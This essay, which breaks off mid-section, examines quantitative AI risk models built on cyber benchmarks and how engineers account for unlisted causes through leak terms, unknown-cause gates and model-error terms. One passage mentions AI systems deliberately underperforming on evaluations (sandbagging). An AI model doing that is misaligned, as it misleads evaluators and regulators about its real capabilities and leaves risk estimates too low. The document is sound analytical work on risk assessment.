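# Estimating the risk from dangerous AI capabilities that no benchmark measures

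## How AI risk models use benchmarks and what they leave out

A quantitative AI risk model is a set of pathways from AI capabilities to harms, with a probability or quantity for each step. Combining the pathways gives a figure, such as a 2% chance of catastrophe in a given year or 100 million dollars of expected damage. Regulators have started to want such figures. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models must estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus yet on what the state of the art is.

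Many of the probabilities in these models depend on benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks), so a dangerous capability that no benchmark measures adds nothing to the total risk estimate. There is still disagreement about how large this missing risk is and whether anyone can sensibly put a number on it.

The method comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the engineering practice of computing the chance of an accident from an explicit set of scenarios. Its first large application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could produce it. AND gates join causes that must all occur together, and OR gates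 join causes when any one of them is enough. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and works forward, branching at each safety system that might work or fail. Once every branch has a probability, the analyst can calculate the chance of the accident.

This approach assumes that someone can identify the ways a system could fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption works well for engineered systems with well-understood parts, but much less well for AI systems that people use for open-ended purposes.

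### The six steps

One of the two leading proposals for modelling AI risk comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the modelling into building scenarios and estimating how likely and severe each one is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn this into six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply them to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

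1. Choose the scenarios. The analysts cross types of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep the ones that have happened often, look realistic and leave room for AI to help. For cyberattacks they ended up with nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading cyber power.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. They use four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance of success splits again into the stages of an attack, such as getting in, moving through the network and encrypting files. Every stage has to work, so the stage probabilities multiply.
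3. Set a baseline without AI. For ransomware gangs that extort smaller firms, the estimate is 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about 0.8 million dollars of damage per success. That comes to 10 × 200 × 0.064 × 0.8 million, or roughly 102 million dollars a year.
4. Pick the indicators. An indicator is any measurement, such as a benchmark score, on which a probability in the model depends. The team went through two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they relied on multiple-choice questions or on another AI to do the marking. It kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles of the "capture the flag" kind, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
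5. Ask specialists how each parameter would change at each level of the indicator. They estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and estimate again. This kind of structured procedure for getting probabilities out of specialists is called expert elicitation. It takes weeks or months, so nine human experts did it for the small-firm ransomware scenario only. For the other eight scenarios the team used a language model playing five different cybersecurity specialists.
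6. Combine everything by simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from the range the experts gave, works out the yearly harm, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible values for the expected harm.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact cyber figures yet. They publish the figures so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

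### From a benchmark score to a probability

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, notes that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. Benchmark scores therefore have to be translated into estimates of risk, and in SaferAI's method the experts do this in step 5.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, shows the translation for a single parameter. The parameter is the chance that a cybercrime group that has already tricked its way into a large company then succeeds in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity specialists five Cybench puzzles of rising difficulty. The easiest had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes,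 and the hardest five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the specialists were asked what the group's chance of success would be if that were the hardest task the AI could solve.

The answers form a curve that relates a model's Cybench result to the malware probability. That probability rose from 25% to between 30 and 35% with the AI models of early 2025, and to between 40 and 65% with a model able to solve the whole benchmark. Anybody can use the curve to find the probability for a new model and put it into the multiplication from step 2. If the probability went from 25% to 50% and nothing else changed, the expected damage for the scenario would double.

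The range at the top is wide, partly because the sample was tiny and partly because two discussion groups reached different views from the same materials. Seven people answered for every task, and the team discarded two people's answers because they had misread the question. On the fourth puzzle, three people in one group settled on 55 to 60%, and two in the other settled on 33%. The higher group reasoned that many gangs have weak technical skills, so an AI that solves such puzzles would help them a great deal. The lower group argued that real malware work is messy and involves many connected problems at once, and that isolated puzzles reveal little about it.

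Murray and colleagues suggest that the biggest uncertainty about AI risk may be which measurements are relevant to the real world, and this disagreement is decent evidence for that. The lower group reduced its estimate because Cybench does not test some of the skills involved. But the same gap could hide an increase in risk, because a later AI model might become very good at those skills while its Cybench score stays the same.

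### A capability that moves no indicator

Let $b$ be a system's benchmark scores and $c$ everything else it can do. In a model of this kind, each parameter that AI can change depends only on $b$, and so does the total risk, $R(b)$. The computed risk is therefore the same for two systems with the same $b$, even if one has a far more dangerous $c$.

The method partly accounts for skills the benchmark doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to consider what else an AI could probably do if it could solve a given puzzle, so the curve includes some allowance for skills that tend to accompany puzzle-solving. But the allowance is the same for every system with the same score, and its accuracy depends on how closely those skills are linked to puzzle-solving. The estimate also stops changing once a system solves every task, even if the system keeps improving. The best Cybench results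 rose from about 20% of the tasks in early 2025 to 55% that autumn.

Engineers have a standard device for causes that are missing from a diagram. Suppose an attacker can get in by phishing, with probability 0.3, or through a software flaw, with probability 0.2 (both figures are invented). An OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. A "leak" term $\lambda$ can stand for all the ways in that nobody drew:

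$$P(\text{gets in}) = 1 - (1-\lambda)(1-0.3)(1-0.2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the answer rises to about 0.50. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important and do not claim to have included every path, but they set it to zero to keep their first models simple. That is understandable, but zero is still an estimate, and almost certainly too low. A leak term also can't account for scenarios missing from the list, because it attaches to a gate within a listed scenario and covers only the missing routes there.

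*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes in general terms between the capabilities relevant to a risk and those that evaluators have adequately assessed, and describes the difference as "a conceptual remainder, not a measurable inventory". The paper also warns that a gap in testing creates uncertainty without proving that a dangerous capability has been missed. Three quite different situations can produce such a gap.

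Some well-known capabilities have no benchmark. Murray and colleagues had none for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, so they used hacking tests instead. Ransom negotiation is a starker case. It depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down, such as a feel for how frightened the victim is and when to settle. The cyber models use Cybench as a proxy for this skill because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attacker can encrypt the victim's files, though the team acknowledges that the fit is poor. The estimated chance of getting paid was about 30% without AI, about 34% with the AI of late 2025, and about 30% with an AI that solves everything in the benchmark. AI may add little to negotiation, but the last estimate would be the same even if that AI were a superb negotiator, because Cybench doesn't test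 negotiation.

Planning is the corresponding example among agentic skills, which an AI needs to carry out a long task on its own. An AI that plans well could choose an attacker's next move, abandon an approach that isn't working and keep a campaign going for weeks. BountyBench tasks need some planning, but Murray and colleagues list more direct tests of agentic skills as future work.

In other cases a test exists but understates what the AI can do. The testers may not have given the AI the right tools or instructions, or the AI may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The risk is then listed but given too low a probability, which makes it an underappreciated risk. Murray and colleagues assume that the evaluations they use in their models are accurate. They acknowledge that one such failure would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and they expect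 that its probability, if included in the model, would outweigh every other parameter.

Risk models also leave out capabilities that nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks and evaluations fail to capture the risks of using AI in new domains and for novel tasks, and Murray and colleagues say that entirely novel AI-enabled attacks would need a different approach from theirs. Even a threat that someone has imagined can be hard to model if it has no history. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline is no attackers and no attempts, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate an absolute number instead.

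The methodology paper justifies focusing more on familiar scenarios by saying that novel ones probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That could well be right, but it is an informal estimate of the risk left out, and the paper offers little support for it beyond the short time horizon.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone can build a negotiation benchmark, and testers can work harder to bring out what an AI can do, but nobody can commission a test for a capability that no one has thought of.

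### Lower bounds and a regulator's limit

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop participants concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because the scenarios they include cover only a fraction of what could go wrong. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack types, and is even harder to achieve for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, because these have no precedents. There is also no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is big enough.

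More thorough work would help only to a limited extent. Murray and colleagues found that experts could estimate a scenario only if it was narrow and detailed, and a narrower scenario covers less of the total risk.

A lower bound on risk is enough for some purposes, such as identifying which pathways matter most or which of two safeguards is more worth paying for. It is not enough to show that a system's risk is below a threshold. Suppose that a developer's model of a new AI system gives a listed risk of 2% a year, meaning that the pathways in the model have a total probability of 2% a year of causing a catastrophe, and that the regulator's limit is 3%. The system passes if the 2% is the whole risk, but if it is a lower bound, the regulator can't tell whether the whole risk is within the limit.

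The unlisted remainder is the probability of harm from capabilities or pathways that the model does not contain and that no indicator tracks. With a listed risk of 2% and a limit of 3%, the system is within the limit only if the remainder is below about one percentage point. (If the two risks are independent, the exact condition on the remainder $r$ is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − $r$) < 0.03, which gives $r$ < 1.02%.) Had the listed risk been 4%, the regulator could have refused the system without considering the remainder. The listed risk is a lower bound on the total, so it can show that a system exceeds the limit but not that it complies. This is why Jackson and colleagues say that threshold-setting may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

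The listed risk is a lower bound only if its figures are not too high, and some of SaferAI's choices push them up. The cyber models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and they leave out most of what defenders might do in response. In the pilot, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each harder puzzle. An overestimate of the listed risk could offset some or all of the remainder. The invented example treats the 2% as correct for the pathways it covers.

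In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used the six-step approach to look for common minimum standards for AI companies. They could calculate figures for cyberattacks, though they describe their parameter values as illustrative. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number, so they gave none. That seems honest, but a regulator who leaves biological weapons out of a total is in effect counting their risk as zero.

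There are four main views on how to handle the remainder. The first is to give it an explicit probability, listed as "something else" next to the named pathways, which raises the total in the example above 2%. The second is to scale up the 2% according to how far early estimates for past systems fell short of the risk those systems turned out to carry. The third follows nuclear regulators, who speak of "completeness uncertainty". It gives the remainder no number and guards against it with safety margins and protections that don't depend on knowing the cause. The fourth and most sceptical view is that no one can assess the remainder's probability, so the regulator's question of whether the true total is under 3% has no answer.

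## The case for adding an explicit probability for unlisted causes

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained about this kind of gap. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) paraphrase the complaint roughly as follows: infinitely many things can go wrong and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts didn't think of, and nobody should trust the total risk estimate, however careful the analysts were.

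Kaplan and Garrick answer that the risk analysis of every alternative has gaps too. A country that doesn't build reactors will get its electricity some other way, so the existence of gaps can't settle whether to build them. That is correct, but the gaps may differ in size. Keeping last year's AI system in service and releasing a new one both carry unlisted risks, but people have had a year to discover some of the old system's risks.

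They define a risk as a set of triples $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ its consequence. Their more constructive answer is to add one more entry, $s_{N+1}$, called "other", to the $N$ scenarios that the analysts have thought of. This entry contains everything else by definition, so the list is logically complete. They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but they think it is slightly more than that, because it replaces a vague worry with the definite question of what probability "other" should have. Analysts can look for evidence on that question as they would on any other question.

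Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, and a frequency as something one could count over repeated trials. On this view, a shortage of data is no reason to withhold a probability, because probabilities are meant for that situation. They also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probability, which is hard to reconcile with elicitation in practice. The two discussion groups in SaferAI's malware pilot worked from the same materials, but their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points.

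Analysts always know that no scenario in "other" has happened yet, because they would have listed any that had. Kaplan and Garrick propose using this as evidence in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If "other" catastrophes occur at an average rate of $\phi$ per year, the chance of getting through $T$ years without one is $e^{-\phi T}$. For three years (an invented figure), that chance is about 5% if the rate is one a year, 91% if it is 3% a year, and 97% if it is 1% a year. Three years without such a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against a rate of one a year, but very weak evidence for 1% over 3%, which is the range that matters to a regulator with a limit of 3%.

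Past counts of events in the "other" category understate how often unlisted scenarios happen, because analysts move each one onto the list after it occurs. If an unlisted scenario happened every year for a decade, the category would still show zero occurrences. A fairer count would include every event that was missing from the list when it happened.

The "other" entry also needs an estimated consequence, which is hard to give for scenarios that nobody has described. The invented regulator example avoids this problem because every figure in it is the probability of the same outcome, a catastrophe.

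Nearly four decades later, in his keynote address *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He proposes broader and deeper modelling that includes sabotage, simultaneous failures at several reactors, and how operators would recover from an accident. He thinks analysts already know how to do most of this but don't because regulations don't require it. He may well be right about nuclear plants. A longer list helps with causes that someone can name, but it will still need an "other" entry, and someone will have to assign that entry a probability.

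### A gate for unknown causes

*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) gives engineers a way to calculate the "other" entry. Dezfuli works at NASA, and the paper is mainly concerned with the loss of a spacecraft's crew. Decision-makers want to know the total probability of failure. Everett and Dezfuli argue that a probabilistic risk assessment gives them only the probability of failure from known, modelled causes, and that people then treat this figure as the total.

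Their repair starts with an OR gate at the top of the fault tree. One input is everything the analysts have modelled, and the other is a single box for unknown causes. Write $P_K$ for the probability of failure from known causes, $P_U$ for the probability from unknown causes, and $P_T$ for the total. If the two kinds of cause are independent, then

$$P_T = P_K + P_U - P_K P_U.$$

The last term removes the double counting of cases in which both kinds of cause occur. Everett and Dezfuli defend the independence assumption on the grounds that analysts have studied the known causes closely enough to understand their implications, so whatever they missed is probably unrelated. Rearranging gives

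$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}.$$

The fault tree supplies only $P_K$, so $P_T$ has to come from outside it. Everett and Dezfuli take it from people familiar with that type of system, who judge how likely the system is to fail from any cause.

SaferAI's methodology gives some support for asking about the total risk separately. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates a broad event, such as whether a state-backed team will break into a network, can draw on implicit knowledge of how such attempts turn out. Breaking the event into specific routes inevitably misses some possibilities that the broad judgement might have covered, so they leave some steps whole. A question about the total risk applies the same reasoning at the top level of the model, though experts there have no past AI catastrophes to draw on, while cybersecurity specialists have seen many break-ins.

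Now take the AI system with a listed risk of 2% a year, and suppose that experts who consider the system as a whole put the total at 5%. Then

$$P_U = \frac{0.05 - 0.02}{1 - 0.02} = 0.0306,$$

so the unlisted remainder is 3.06%. This is slightly more than the gap of three percentage points, because in about 0.06% of years (2% of 3.06%) a listed cause and an unlisted cause would both be at work. The regulator could tolerate a remainder of at most 1.02%, so the system fails by a wide margin.

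Dividing $P_T - P_K$ by $1 - P_K$ gives the probability of failure when no listed cause occurs, whether or not listed and unlisted causes are independent. The numerator is the probability of a failure in which no listed cause is at work, and the denominator is the probability that no listed cause occurs. This is helpful for AI, where independence looks doubtful because a system that can carry out a listed attack is probably also more likely to have some dangerous skill that isn't on the list.

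Both inputs are uncertain, so Everett and Dezfuli repeat the calculation with probability distributions. In their illustration, the known risk has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the total risk has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A simulation with 10,000 draws gives an unknown risk with a mean of about 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Putting the two means into the simple formula gives 0.22, so the simulation mainly adds an estimate of the spread.

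Everett and Dezfuli derive a distribution for $P_U$, the risk from unknown causes, only for the special case in which its uncertainty is perfectly correlated with that of $P_K$, the risk from known causes. In that case, if the true $P_K$ lies at the 90th percentile of its range, then so does the true $P_U$, and one can apply the formula percentile by percentile. Without that assumption, one has to find the distribution that would combine with the known risk to produce the total. This is called deconvolution, and they leave it for others. They see arguments for and against correlation. Novel scenarios share nothing with the listed ones, which suggests independence, but if poor safety management makes the known causes likely, it probably makes the unknown ones likely too. A rough calculation suggests that with independent uncertainties, the mean in their illustration would hardly change, but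 the standard deviation would be about 0.10 instead of 0.07.

They also define a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that the analysis has found:

$$C = \frac{P_K}{P_T}.$$

In the regulator's example, $C$ is 2/5, or 0.4. The factor lets the analysis count as evidence about the total. Suppose experts put the total at 0.3 before they see any analysis, and analyses of this kind usually find about 30% of the risk. If an analysis then reports a risk of 0.1, it implies a total of roughly 0.33. Everett and Dezfuli use distributions instead of these single figures and get a mean of 0.32 for the total, with the standard deviation falling from 0.1 to 0.079. They allow $C$ to exceed 1, in case the analysis overstates the risk. That would be useful for SaferAI's cyber models, which assume attackers face no working safeguards.

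In this illustration, the engineering analysis changed the answer little. A full fault tree moved the estimate of the total only from 0.30 to 0.32. In the regulator's example, the verdict likewise depends entirely on the experts' 5%, and the 2% determines only how much of that 5% is attributed to named causes. If a direct judgement of the total determines the answer, it is fair to ask what the model is for.

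Everett and Dezfuli would say the combined model is useful for other decisions. They want a box for unknown causes at every level of the tree, so that engineers can see which subsystems probably carry the most hidden risk and test those first. The boxes also let engineers update the model after successes. A run of good flights barely changes $P_K$, but it can lower $P_U$ a lot, because a large hidden flaw would probably have shown up by then. A developer could treat months of closely watched trial use the same way, as long as the trial resembled the eventual use.

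All these boxes need numbers, which seems like an unreasonable burden. Everett and Dezfuli reply that ordinary PRA already makes assumptions about the same quantities, and the most optimistic ones possible, since leaving the boxes out amounts to setting $C$ to 1 everywhere. Their logic seems right to me, but it shows only that 1 is a bad value, not how to find a good one.

### Leak probabilities in Bayesian networks

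People who build Bayesian networks have long used the same device, which they call a leak term. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and arrows run from "parent" nodes to the nodes they influence. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk has become intolerable, with nodes for variables such as the quality of AI-written attack code. SaferAI's team also uses a Bayesian network in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, to model the risk without AI in its cyber scenarios.

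A node with $n$ yes-or-no parents needs a table of $2^n$ probabilities. A "noisy OR" gate needs only $n$, under the assumption that each cause $i$, when present, has probability $p_i$ of being enough to produce the effect, independently of the others. The effect then has probability $1 - \prod(1-p_i)$, with the product taken over the causes present.

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, used gates of this kind in a network of about 30 nodes for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. He remarks that such a network is never complete, and so he adds a base rate $p_0$ for "all other causes". One of his nodes is late-season growth, which makes a tree more vulnerable to cold. His expert put its probability at 0.8 after late pruning alone, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone, and 0.1 when none of the listed causes was present. That 0.1 is the leak. For late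 pruning and a warm autumn together, Henrion's formula gives

$$1 - (1-0.1)\times\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.1}\times\frac{1-0.6}{1-0.1} \approx 0.91,$$

and the expert's own direct estimate was 0.9.

The divisions by 0.9 are needed because the expert's 0.8 for late pruning already includes growth from unlisted causes. Díez (2013), in *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate*, defines each probability with every other cause absent and treats the leak as a separate, anonymous cause. Under that definition, the figure for late pruning is $1 - 0.2/0.9$, or about 0.78. *Building Decision Models*, a set of lecture slides, describes the two versions as mathematically equivalent but notes that they require asking the expert different questions. If a specialist's estimate for phishing already allows for other ways into a network, an analyst who adds a leak without Henrion's correction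 will count those other ways twice.

Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, defines the leak as the probability that an effect is present when all its modelled causes are absent, which is the same as Everett and Dezfuli's $P_U$. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) describes the leak as a cause that is always "on". A separate leak node for every effect would have almost doubled the size of the medical network in that paper, so its builders included the leaks in the probability tables instead.

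In an AI risk network, the effect of a leak depends heavily on which node it is added to. The OR gate for getting into a network, with phishing at 0.3 and a software flaw at 0.2, gave 0.44 without a leak and about 0.50 with a leak of 0.1. If every listed scenario contained that gate and the other steps stayed the same, the leak would raise the listed risk from 2% to about 2.25%. To also cover missing scenarios, the leak must be on the final node, "catastrophe", whose parents are the scenarios. If experts put the total risk at 5% and the listed risk is 2%, this leak is 3.06%.

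A leak also changes what analysts can learn from an incident. Suppose an attacker gets in and nobody knows how. Without a leak, the network assigns zero probability to an unlisted route being responsible, and no evidence can raise it. With a leak of 0.1, the probability that neither listed route worked is 0.056/0.496, or about 11%, and investigators can raise it as they rule out phishing and software flaws. Henrion warns more generally that entering 0 can have drastically different effects from entering 0.01.

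If the probability for unlisted causes (the "leak") is fixed, AI systems with the same benchmark scores still get the same risk estimate. Modellers could make the leak depend on something else, such as how long testers have spent with the system, but they would then have to estimate that relationship too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A different way to get a number is to ask how likely the model is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the proposition that the report's argument is sound. The report gives $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, but what everyone wants to know is $P(X)$. The catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound, so

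$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The second product is the model-error term. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The model-error term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

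This happens because the first term can never exceed $P(X \mid A)$. As the report's estimate shrinks towards zero, the total approaches the model-error term. For larger risks the correction may be trivial, as in Ord and colleagues' example of a change from 10% to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues base their estimates of $P(\text{not } A)$ on the record of mistakes in science. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database have been retracted. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this range as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

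They then split soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate ($T$), the model built from it is adequate ($M$), and the calculations are correct ($C'$). If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C').$$

"Probing the Improbable" bases its estimate of calculation errors on hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations even though lives depend on it. Allowing for risk analysts being more careful, the paper suggests that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not an unreasonable estimate. It is harder to estimate how often a model is inadequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because, although they understood the physics, they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Of the historical cases, this omission is the closest to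 a missing pathway in an AI risk model.

Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly probability of a particular disaster was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a flaw in the safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as stronger evidence of safety than it is, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction.

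In the regulator's example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer's model is sound, and that if it isn't, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10%. Then

$$P(X) = 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.028.$$

The total is 2.8%, so the system is just within the limit. The model-error term contributes 1 of those 2.8 percentage points. If the developer's model had given 0.01% instead of 2%, the total would have been 1.009%, nearly all of it from the model-error term.

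The expert total of 5% led to a refusal and the model-error term leads to approval only because the two methods had different inputs. With a 90% chance that the model is sound, the total would reach 5% only if the risk under an unsound model were 32%. The table shows how the total changes with these two judgements when the listed risk is 2%.

| Chance that the model is unsound | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if the risk is then 10% | Total if the risk is then 30% |
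|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 7.6% |

In the first column of totals, allowing for error lowers the estimate. Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, and answer that when $P(X \mid A)$ is extremely low, practically any other value will be higher. That answer works for an estimate of one in a billion but is much weaker for 2%, where a flawed model might easily have overstated the risk.

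Ord and colleagues admit that $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to find. They suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments had a serious flaw, this probability would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They think it would be overly bold to claim that without a substantive argument.

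For AI risk models, it is also hard to say what "sound" should mean. Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be adequate, meaning precise enough for the purpose at hand. For a regulator with a margin of one percentage point, an adequate model is one that omits less than about one point of risk. A 90% chance of that seems generous, given that participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling thought current scenario sets might cover only a fraction of what could go wrong. Someone who takes that view seriously should make $P(A)$ small. But as $P(A)$ approaches zero, $P(X)$ approaches $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, and estimating that means judging the total risk mostly without the model, so the analyst is back to asking experts for $P_T$.

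### Averaging several models

In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several risk models with different assumptions and comparing or combining their results. One technique is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it is likely to predict. Weather forecasters have used it to get better-calibrated probabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that people can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions agree on it, and that any disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

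Averaging is a sensible way to deal with disagreement between models, but it can't supply what they all lack. The average is

$$\bar{P}(X) = \sum_k w_k P_k(X),$$

where $P_k(X)$ is the risk according to model $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. If a pathway contributes nothing to any of the models, it contributes nothing to the average. Three models that give 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% will average 2% with equal weights, and no choice of weights can take the result above 2.5%, even if the true risk is 5%.

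Averaging also works badly when only some of the models omit a pathway. If one of three models includes a pathway that adds three percentage points to the risk, and the other two leave it out by mistake, an equally weighted average rises by only one point. Once somebody has found the pathway, it makes more sense to add it to the other two models.

AI risk models are quite likely to share omissions because they draw on the same few benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues suggest that groups could also share components, such as a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. That would save work and make results easier to compare, but any gap in the catalogue would carry over to every model that uses it. Weather forecasters can check the weights they give to different models against the next day's weather, but there are no outcomes for checking models of catastrophic AI risk, so a model that leaves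 out something important may not lose any weight.

Ord and colleagues think a second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Their example is a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The first argument was that any such black holes would evaporate. The second covered the possibility that the first was wrong: if dangerous black holes could persist, cosmic rays would already have produced them and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI equivalent would have to give some reason to expect safety even if the list of dangerous capabilities is badly incomplete, and another scenario model doesn't do that.

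We can repair the average by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these models is adequate", with its own weight and risk. This hypothesis is the model-error term. If the three models have a combined weight of 0.9 and an average risk of 2%, and the catch-all has a weight of 0.1 and a risk of 10%, the overall risk is again 2.8%.

### Where a judgement of the total could come from

All these methods eventually require someone to judge a risk that the model doesn't describe. For rockets, that judgment can draw on a historical record. Everett and Dezfuli observe that the failure probability of launch vehicles has historically levelled off at around 1 in 200 per launch, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than 1 in 500. They also note that most engineered systems are evolutionary, meaning that new ones resemble old ones. The main objection to using their gate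 for AI is that AI has no comparable record. There have been no catastrophes to count, and it is unclear how well the safety of one generation of systems predicts the safety of the next.

Everett and Dezfuli reply that needing a belief about the total is not a real constraint, because someone without one would have "no grounds for even suspecting" that unknown causes exist. This reply has some merit, since anyone who complains that 2% is too low already believes that $P_T$ is more than 2%.

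How a list of causes was made can be a reason to think the total risk is higher than the list suggests. SaferAI's team, for example, kept nine cyber scenarios from a space of hundreds of combinations and had no benchmark for social engineering. Facts like these show that the unlisted risk is above zero, but the formula needs a figure for it.

For cases with little information, Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting from a non-informative prior, a distribution that favours no value over another, and updating it with whatever evidence is available. The result depends heavily on what one counts, and the mathematics doesn't determine which count is right. Starting from a uniform prior, $n$ years of operation without a catastrophe give an estimate of $1/(n+2)$ for the following year. If the regulator counts ten years of experience with similar AI systems, the estimated total risk is 8.3%. If the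 regulator counts each of ten systems separately over those ten years, $n$ is 100 and the estimate is just under 1%. The total risk can't be that low if the listed risk of 2% is correct.

So the reply doesn't show that a usable $P_T$ exists for AI, but there is still a more modest argument for the explicit term. A regulator who approves the system because 2% is less than 3% is acting as if the remainder were below 1.02%, even if nobody has written that down. Writing it down lets other people dispute it. The judgement can also be coarser than a single figure, because the regulator only needs to know whether the total is above or below 3%. Experts who can't choose between 5% and 10% still agree that the total is too high. If their range runs from 2.5% to 10%, the remainder is anywhere from about 0.5% to 8.2%, and the regulator at least learns that the model isn't enough to settle the question.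 Experiments can test how well people judge such totals.

The completeness factor lets analysts estimate total risk without a view on how often AI systems cause catastrophes. Everett and Dezfuli used a mean of 0.3 as an illustration because it roughly fits NASA's guidance for new systems developed under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. Dividing the listed risk of 2% by 0.3 gives a total of about 6.7%. Accepting that figure requires believing that the people who model AI risk miss about as large a share of the risk as the Shuttle's analysts did.

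## The case for scaling up the estimate from the record of past systems

The NASA guidance behind that factor of 0.3 draws on a comparison between what analysts could have calculated about new systems and how those systems later performed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett present this comparison in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* and derive a rule from it, which is to estimate the known risk and then add a multiple of it. Engineers routinely hold reserves for cost, weight and schedule, but space and nuclear agencies had encouraged PRA without asking for a similar reserve on the probability of an accident.

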